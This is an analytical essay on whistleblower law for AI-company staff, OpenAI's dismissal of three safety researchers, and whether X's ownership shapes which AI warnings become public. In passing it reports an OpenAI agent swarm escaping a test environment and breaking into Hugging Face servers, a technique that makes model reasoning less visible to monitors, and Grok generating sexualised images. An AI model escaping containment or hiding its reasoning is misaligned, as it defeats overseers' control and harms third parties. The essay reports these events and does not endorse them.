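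A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" even if the company has broken no law, but the danger has to result from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
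- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out most of the harms that AI staff have complained about. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred people to kill themselves on separate occasions wouldn't meet the threshold, because no single incident would be large enough. Timnit Gebru's concerns about prejudice and Shane Jones's about DALL-E 3 wouldn't count either. Devin Kim's warning about biological weapons comes closest, but xAI dismissed him two weeks before the governor signed the Act.

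Employees can also report a company for breaking the Act's other rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must publish a safety framework and follow it, so their safety promises can become legal duties. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act, The Information reported that xAI's release of the model Grok Code Fast 1 had already violated the safety policy the company published that August. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation. If xAI broke its published framework today, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, and its safety staff could report it.

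Covered employees could report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, the public, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although anyone may report a critical safety incident to that office.

The public may not learn much from these reports, because the Act exempts them from California's public records law. The attorney general can pass them to legislators and other authorities and, from 2027, must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that the reports might contain information that threatens public safety. That justifies withholding a description of how to get weapon instructions out of a model, but it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that managers ignored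 a failed test.

The Act is stronger on remedies. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and has to consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. A company can't enforce a contract that prevents a protected report, but it can still enforce one that forbids the employee to publish the same facts.

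### California's older laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects every employee, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. It covers reports to government agencies and to people in the company who can deal with the problem. Because of SB 53, an engineer outside the safety team can now report a breach of the company's published framework under section 1102.5, but still has no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

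Two less familiar California laws, sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, can protect a post. They forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, or to make them abandon a political cause by threatening to fire them. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes campaigning for a cause as well as for a candidate. An engineer who posts "Congress should ban models like ours" therefore has a better claim than one who posts "Our model is dangerous". The company could answer that it objected to the leak of confidential information and not to the politics, or that a single dismissal doesn't amount to a policy. Breaking these sections is also a crime, but a corporation can be fined at most $5,000.

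Section 232.5 forbids employers to punish anyone for disclosing information about working conditions. The disclosure can be to any audience, and employees don't have to act together, as the NLRA requires. A team lead who posted about midnight shifts before a release could rely on it, even if the NLRA excluded them as a supervisor. But the section doesn't permit employees to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information, and a warning about a model's abilities is hardly about working conditions.

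Staff have used these older laws against an AI company's confidentiality rules. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a California appeals court let workers pursue claims that Google's rules unlawfully restricted their speech and their right to report misconduct. The court rejected Google's argument that federal labor law left such disputes to the NLRB. Google later settled for $27 million.

### The securities regulator and OpenAI's agreements

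The federal rule in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The rule also applies to privately held companies. Cooley's *Rule 21F-17(a)* describes a case in which the SEC charged an officer of NS8, a private company that made fraud-detection software.

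In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements broke this rule. Their letter to the SEC's chair was on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. Grassley then asked OpenAI how many employees had requested this consent since the start of 2023 and whether the company had granted it.

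The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. If the allegations were true, OpenAI's current policy on contacting the authorities corrects the most serious problem, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to speak publicly.

The SEC's penalties for agreements that violate Rule 21F-17 can be small. In the first such case, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The rule also doesn't obviously apply to a dangerous model unless the company has misled investors about it. SpaceX's listing made it easier to argue that the rule applies at xAI, because a listed company has to tell investors about its main risks.

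Another federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It therefore covers staff at the owners of X, Instagram, YouTube and LinkedIn. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), however, the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who believed the company's financial controls were inadequate and lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper. The court held that the Act protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not leaks to the press. An engineer who used X to accuse SpaceX of misleading investors about Grok would have the same problem.

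### The federal bill and New York's law

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would fill the largest gap in SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at any company, whatever their job. They could report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. They could also report security so weak that someone might steal an advanced model.

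Employees who won would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could force them into arbitration first. A researcher on $300,000 a year who was out of work for six months would receive $300,000 in back pay, where the NLRB would award $150,000. But the bill would protect only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company, so it would not cover a researcher who posted a warning on X.

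The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no progress on the bill between its introduction and June 2026. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill or any of the broader frontier AI bills.

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, has no whistleblower protection. The original bill included some, but legislators removed it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explained. The governor signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to a new state office, but doesn't prohibit companies from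 firing employees who do so.

Staff in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law. *New York Governor Signs Whistleblower Legislation* (Popovich, 2021) describes an amendment that extended it to former employees. Since that amendment, the law has also protected people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. An ordinary engineer in New York can therefore report more kinds of danger than one in California, although California is the state with special protection for AI whistleblowers. The employee generally has to try to tell the employer before going to a public body. The law doesn't cover posts.

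### Europe protects some public warnings

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects reports to the company and to public authorities. It also protects public disclosure if the person meets one of these conditions:

1. They reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
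2. They reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

The person must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it reveals a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. Someone who meets these conditions may reveal trade secrets if that is necessary to expose the breach, and isn't liable for defamation or for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If an employee shows that they made the disclosure and suffered harm, such as being fired, the company must prove that it had a good reason for its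 action. Employees can't give up these rights by signing an agreement.

The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, it covered AI only where other subjects were involved, such as product safety or data protection, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reported. The EU has postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but FaceUp, which sells reporting software, lists the whistleblower provision under its original date. The European Commission's AI Office also started enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

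The AI Office runs an online inbox where staff can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Staff in California can use it too, but AIWI points out that the directive's protection against retaliation applies only to people whose contracts are under EU law. An xAI engineer in Palo Alto could therefore be fired for reporting to the AI Office and have no remedy in Europe.

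Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and these laws vary. Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, note in their guide that many countries treat public disclosure as a last resort. The Commission found in 2024 that several countries had not properly implemented the protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a company may run its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

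The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting the directive, so Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. It covers a public disclosure if the person reasonably believes the allegation is substantially true, is not speaking for personal gain, and is acting reasonably by going public. Usually the person must also have raised the matter before or have good reason to fear retaliation. The conditions are looser if the problem is exceptionally serious. A contract can't override the Act, so DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism could not lawfully stop a warning the Act protects.

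### A researcher who sees no broken law

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tests models for biological risks. The next model passes every test in the company's published framework, but the researcher thinks the tests are too easy and that the model would help an amateur make a weapon. The company intends to release the model, and the researcher knows of no law that the release would break. The researcher reports the danger to an authority on 1 March and posts a warning on X two weeks later.

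| Where the researcher works, and the law | Report on 1 March | Post on X two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Protected | Not protected |
| California, general whistleblower law | Not protected | Not protected |
| California, political activity | Probably not protected | Possibly, if it calls for a law or a ban |
| California, working conditions | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
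| Any state, SEC rule | Only if the company may have misled investors | Not protected |
| Any state, proposed federal Act | Would be protected | Would not be protected |
| New York, general whistleblower law | Protected, normally after telling the employer | Not protected |
| France, EU directive | Protected if the researcher reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Protected if the danger seems imminent, manifest or irreversible |

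In California, the researcher's report to the attorney general would still help them a little after the post. If the company fired them, they could argue that the report contributed to the decision, and the company would have to prove that it would have fired them for the post alone. That would be easy if the post contained confidential test results. The post gives the company a lawful reason for a dismissal that might otherwise be hard to defend. Someone who has already reported a danger may therefore be safer not speaking publicly, even if the attorney general is slow to respond.

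The researcher in France has a different problem. The directive protects only people who suspect a breach, and the researcher thought the company had broken no law. That may have been wrong, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the company may be failing in that duty if its tests really are too easy. The researcher could wait until about 1 June for the authority to act, or 1 September in a justified case, but the company might release the model before then. The risk that terrorists could use the model to start an epidemic is a strong example of irreversible damage, which would justify posting at once.

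If no breach is plausible, European human rights law might still help. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements in Luxembourg. The arrangements were legal. A Luxembourg court fined Halet €1,000, but in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the information outweighed the harm to his employer. Judges would weigh those interests afresh in each case, so a researcher could not know the result before posting.

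### Would hiding the post count as retaliation?

Suppose the researcher works for xAI and keeps the job, but X quietly shows the post to fewer people. The proposed federal Act would probably not help, since it forbids discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment". SB 53 forbids retaliation but doesn't define the term, so a judge might apply the law if X suspended the researcher's account because of the report to the attorney general. The law wouldn't apply if X hid the post because of the post itself.

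The EU directive defines retaliation more broadly, as any "direct or indirect act or omission" that a disclosure prompts in a work-related context and that causes unjustified harm. Its examples include damage to someone's reputation, "particularly in social media". xAI's researcher in Paris could argue that hiding a protected post fits this definition. X could reply that it ranks posts as a platform, not as an employer, and that a smaller audience isn't the kind of harm the directive covers. No court appears to have decided the question. The researcher would first have to show that X had hidden the post. If they then won the argument over the definition, X would have to justify hiding it, and the researcher wouldn't need to prove X's motive.

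## When is an employer justified in limiting what staff disclose?

AI companies can legally forbid most public warnings by staff, but not every ban is reasonable. Companies have several good reasons for secrecy, and each justifies a different limit on what staff disclose.

### The employers' case

AI companies spend billions of dollars on research that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. US federal law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. That can include failures, since a competitor who learns that a training method didn't work can avoid wasting months on it. A company can therefore reasonably forbid staff to publish how it trains its models, and even some disappointing results. It is much harder to justify hiding that managers released a model after it failed a safety test.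 Competitors would learn little from that, and secrecy would mainly spare the company embarrassment. The same law also lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation.

Employers can reasonably apply their strictest disclosure rules to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, and the company could never get them back. Such a theft is plausible. Authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in 2026 for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Companies have good reason to restrict access to the weights, monitor work devices and keep their security arrangements secret. But if the weights are that dangerous, someone outside the company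 needs to know when its security is poor.

An employer can fairly limit the disclosure of details that would help attackers. Google's security researchers normally give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish the details, and an AI company can fairly ask its staff for similar patience. A prompt that gets weapon instructions out of a model should perhaps stay secret permanently. Keeping the prompt secret doesn't justify hiding the conclusion that a model could help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such judgements about their own models.

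Users' privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, but it is a weak reason to withhold statistics. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, without exposing any of them.

Companies also need candid debate. Staff may stop raising half-formed worries if they expect to read them in a newspaper, and Achiam feared that product teams would stop confiding in safety staff. This justifies keeping drafts and who argued for what private, but not hiding that managers overruled a warning from staff. Months before a serious security incident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models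 could ship on time, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The public could learn about that exchange without learning who took part in it or how the models work.

A company preparing to sell shares to the public has another reason to limit what staff disclose. US law restricts what it may tell investors outside its prospectus, so lawyers usually advise everyone at the company to say as little as possible. In 2004, Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because regulators might have treated the interview as improper promotion. But the rules exist to stop companies from promoting their shares, and a warning about a dangerous model hardly does that. Insiders also can't tip off friends who trade on the information, but in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) the Supreme Court found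 no illegal tip where insiders had spoken to expose a fraud at their company.

None of these reasons by itself justifies a ban on opinions drawn from public facts. On 10 September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni wrote online that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The post revealed no secret. Readers might treat it as a leak because an insider wrote it, but they could treat an insider's praise the same way, and AI companies seldom discourage praise.

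Balesni lost his job about three weeks later. OpenAI's stated reason was that he and two colleagues had broken its rules on sensitive information.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the incident. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

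On 1 September, The Information reported on a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, the security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. California generally forbids employers to demand access to personal messages, but makes an exception when an employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

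OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, and suspected them of giving him details of its model designs. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and committed a breach of trust. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI has not publicly specified what information the researchers mishandled.

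OpenAI has a good case even without those details. Safety researchers know about unreleased designs because they have to test them. If they discuss their work with outsiders in disappearing messages, the company can't check what they revealed and has to rely on trust. An alleged leak and an alleged bugging within a few weeks would make any company less trusting.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied being The Information's source and answered the accusations separately:

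- Korbak had to communicate closely with METR, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while he did so. He had tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

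They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but they said OpenAI had never raised the accusation with them.

Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In the letter, the three argued that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that nobody could know the limits if conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would help whichever account is true, because it would protect secrets better than one staff have to guess.

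Both sides argued their case on X, which OpenAI did not own, so any chilling effect on OpenAI's staff came from its power as an employer.

The leak that started the investigation is a hard case for any rule about trade secrets, because people who cared about safety had reasons to want both disclosure and secrecy. Developers rely on a model's visible reasoning to notice when it is planning something harmful, so the public has an interest in knowing that a company is making that reasoning harder to read. The psychologist Gary Marcus made this argument the next day (Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*). But even if a whistleblower left out how the technique works, revealing that OpenAI was using it might encourage competitors to try it. The researchers wrote that the article had undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

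Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. No lawsuit over the dismissals appears to have become public by early December.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-like access (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

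### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team trying to keep advanced AI under human control, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

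Aschenbrenner also described an earlier conflict over a memo he had written, which argued that OpenAI was failing to protect its model weights and research from foreign spies. He sent it to the board after a major security incident. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI officially warned him for this, and that before firing him it questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

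If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the leak was at most part of the reason, and OpenAI punished him for taking a security problem to the board, whose job includes hearing such concerns. But this is only his side of the dispute, and safety may not have been the only source of tension. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. Izmailov's case is even harder to judge because so little about it is public.

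The case of the safety executive who opposed ChatGPT's erotica feature, reported in February 2026, did not involve secrets. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. If either side releases Aschenbrenner's document, outsiders can at least compare it with what OpenAI had already published. Judging a discrimination accusation depends much more on witnesses.

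OpenAI employs thousands of people, and many of them worry about safety. Some of those employees would lose their jobs for ordinary reasons even if the company never retaliated, so three disputes in under three years may not reflect a pattern of retaliation.

### Telling a real reason from a pretext

A pretext is a false reason that an employer gives to hide the real one. Employers seldom admit to this, so courts rely on indirect signs. In many American retaliation cases, the employee has to show that the stated reason was false. But under California's general whistleblower law, the employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). A company can therefore lose even if it also had a genuine reason. SB 53 later adopted the same test.

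Timing is usually the first sign, but it is ambiguous in the OpenAI researchers' case. All three had spoken publicly in September about the dangers of AI. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. But the dismissals also came a month after the article about Astra. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an employer doesn't have to abandon a plan because the employee has since complained. If OpenAI had begun investigating the three before 10 September, Balesni's post that day can't have prompted the investigation.

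Courts also ask how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for pacing AI development, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed people for signing it. That makes it less likely that the company fired these three merely for expressing worries in public, although their own posts were blunter than a petition. A better comparison would be staff who sent outsiders disappearing messages or accidentally opened an executive's email. If OpenAI had let several of them off with a warning, its explanation would look much weaker, but probably only OpenAI has those records.

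Employers who invent a reason often change it later. The explanations for these dismissals became public in stages:

| When | Source | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On dismissal | OpenAI, according to Korbak | How he communicated with METR |
| On dismissal | OpenAI, according to Wang | Her access to an executive's email |
| 1 October | OpenAI's first statement | Broken policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information |
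| 9 October | OpenAI's statement on X | Broken policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust |
| 9 October | OpenAI to Fortune | A pattern of misconduct |
| Late October | Press reports | Signal chats with Greenblatt |

These explanations are vague, but they don't clearly contradict one another. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quoted the word "accessing" from the first statement, and that word fits the accusation against Wang. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, whereas Korbak says OpenAI gave him his communication with METR as the reason. This is the closest the explanations come to being inconsistent, but OpenAI left that reason out rather than denying it.

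It is more suspicious that three people who campaigned for the same cause lost their jobs together over different accusations. OpenAI may have disliked their campaign and looked for violations until it found some. Or it may have investigated one leak, questioned everyone close to the subject and discovered unrelated problems. Wang's case is the hardest to explain as a simple breach of the rules. If she reported her own mistake within minutes, as she says, most companies would probably just fix her email access.

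Documents could settle much of this. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only orally, so he has no written version to compare with later explanations. A company that fires someone for breaking a rule can normally point to the rule and say when the person broke it. OpenAI does have a written rule against using unauthorised "alternative communication channels", and the Signal chats may have broken it, but the company has not said publicly whether it relied on that rule. In a lawsuit, the researchers could demand the security team's report and the executives' messages about them. Any messages to Greenblatt that had already disappeared would be harder to recover, which could hurt either side.

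On the public evidence, OpenAI probably did object to how much the researchers told outsiders. Balesni gave much the same account, and Free Press Journal quoted his complaint that the company had dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". The two sides may therefore disagree less about what happened than about who decides which information is sensitive when a researcher's job includes talking to outsiders.

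If so, OpenAI may not have needed a pretext. METR is a private organisation, so California's SB 53 would not protect Korbak for telling it about a danger. The researchers would have a better claim if they had warned their own managers about a specific risk of catastrophe. Balesni's discussions with senior executives might qualify, but the letter describes them as work on industry commitments and doesn't mention such a warning.

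## Has platform ownership changed which AI risks become public?

People who warned about OpenAI or Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 usually gave their names, and many posted on X. Those who warned about xAI mostly spoke to reporters anonymously. Musk's ownership of X may have kept xAI's staff quiet, but other differences between xAI and its competitors could also explain this pattern.

| Employer | Who warned, and when | Channel | Named? | Still employed there? |
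| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | The New York Times | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Shane Jones, December 2023 | LinkedIn | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Jan Leike, May 2024 | X | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 13 signatories of the right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Open letter | 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Meta | Sarah Wynn-Williams, April 2025 | Senate testimony | Yes | No |
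| xAI | Workers who trained Grok, September 2025 | Business Insider | Mostly not | Some |
| X and xAI | Safety staff, during 2025 | Internal meetings, then The Washington Post | No | Unclear |
| xAI | Two former employees, February 2026 | The Verge | No | No |
| Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | X | Yes | No |
| xAI | Devin Kim, June 2026 | Lawsuit | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | X | Yes | No |
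| Anthropic | Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | X | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Mikita Balesni, September 2026 | Online post | Yes | Yes, until OpenAI dismissed him three weeks later |

The table can only include warnings that became public, so it is better evidence of which channels people used than of how many people were worried. None of the xAI warnings in it began as a post on X. Kim is the only person who clearly put his name to one of these warnings, and he did so in court almost nine months after xAI dismissed him.

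### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to build such systems safely. He also suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

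Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His critics pointed out that he had worked at Anthropic only briefly (accounts range from six weeks to four months) and not on safety. He was therefore a less informed witness than some of the colleagues who backed him.

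Within hours, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and added that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he did not adopt Coxon's remedy. In an essay the day before, Amodei had called for slowing development without halting training.

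The first post had more than 100 million views within days, and paddo counted 169 million by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's very similar post about OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team drew about 1 million. One person can account for several views, and the figures come from X, but such a large difference is unlikely to be an error.

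Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. That may give him too much credit, because Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned.

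### Did Musk or X promote the warning?

Musk could have reposted Coxon's thread or had X raise its ranking. Lichtenberg, paddo and Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) all discuss the thread's success, but none mentions him doing either. Outsiders can't see changes to a post's ranking score, so X could have raised the thread's ranking without their knowing.

Several other things helped the thread spread. Eighteen minutes before Coxon posted it, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. His colleagues' replies made the story much bigger, and X's ranking formula favours posts that its model predicts people will reply to or share.

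The public had also become more hostile to the industry. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. There was hardly any such opposition when Leike resigned. Lichtenberg also suggests that a belief can spread largely because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

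The timing doesn't fit a campaign by Musk against his competitors either. In May 2024, he was suing OpenAI, and after Leike's departure he wrote on X that safety was evidently not a top priority there. In February 2026, the month Sharma resigned, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", a remark that IBTimes UK later used as a headline. If Musk wanted X to boost warnings about rivals, Leike's and Sharma's posts were obvious candidates, yet they reached far fewer people than Coxon's. He had less reason to want Coxon's thread to spread, because by July 2026 he had changed his mind and written, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026).

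Musk's ownership of X could still amplify warnings about his rivals without any tampering. Axios describes X as the place where AI researchers debate and sometimes break news before other media catch up. If staff at OpenAI and Anthropic speak freely there but staff at xAI do not, readers will hear much more about the dangers of Claude and ChatGPT than about Grok's. They could easily conclude that xAI is safer, when its staff may just be quieter.

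Competitors' staff partly make up for this by criticising xAI themselves. In July 2025, TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Marks of Anthropic had criticised xAI on X for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". X evidently left the posts up long enough for the press to report them. In 2026, according to an article on Encode AI's site, a group founded by two former OpenAI employees co-wrote a letter warning SpaceX's investors about xAI's safety record. Outsiders could notice that a safety report was missing, but they can mostly judge only what xAI publishes, so they could not know whether an xAI manager had ignored a warning.

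### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's managers do seem to have ignored warnings about Grok's images. In February 2026, The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly told managers, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children and celebrities. They had done so before the scandal that began in the last days of 2025, when users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs if someone asked it to on X.

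Musk treated this as a joke at first. He had Grok put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt. After journalists pointed out that users were doing the same to pictures of children, he said that anyone who made illegal images would "suffer consequences". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

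The public learned about the problem in stages:

| When | What became public | Who revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Grok's video tool made nude images of Taylor Swift | A reporter at The Verge who tested it |
| September 2025 | Workers had seen users ask Grok for sexual material involving children | Current and former xAI workers, through Business Insider |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Grok was undressing people on X on a huge scale | Users, victims and outside researchers |
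| February 2026 | Safety staff had warned managers | Anonymous insiders, through The Washington Post |

The press had published good evidence of the danger before the scandal broke, and most of the sources for that evidence did not need X to reach the public. Insiders could add that managers knew about the danger, but this came out about a month after the images had spread, too late to prevent the harm.

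Staff at other AI companies have also been slow to go public. OpenAI owns no social network, but the public learned only after a serious security incident that its employees had warned executives about poor monitoring.

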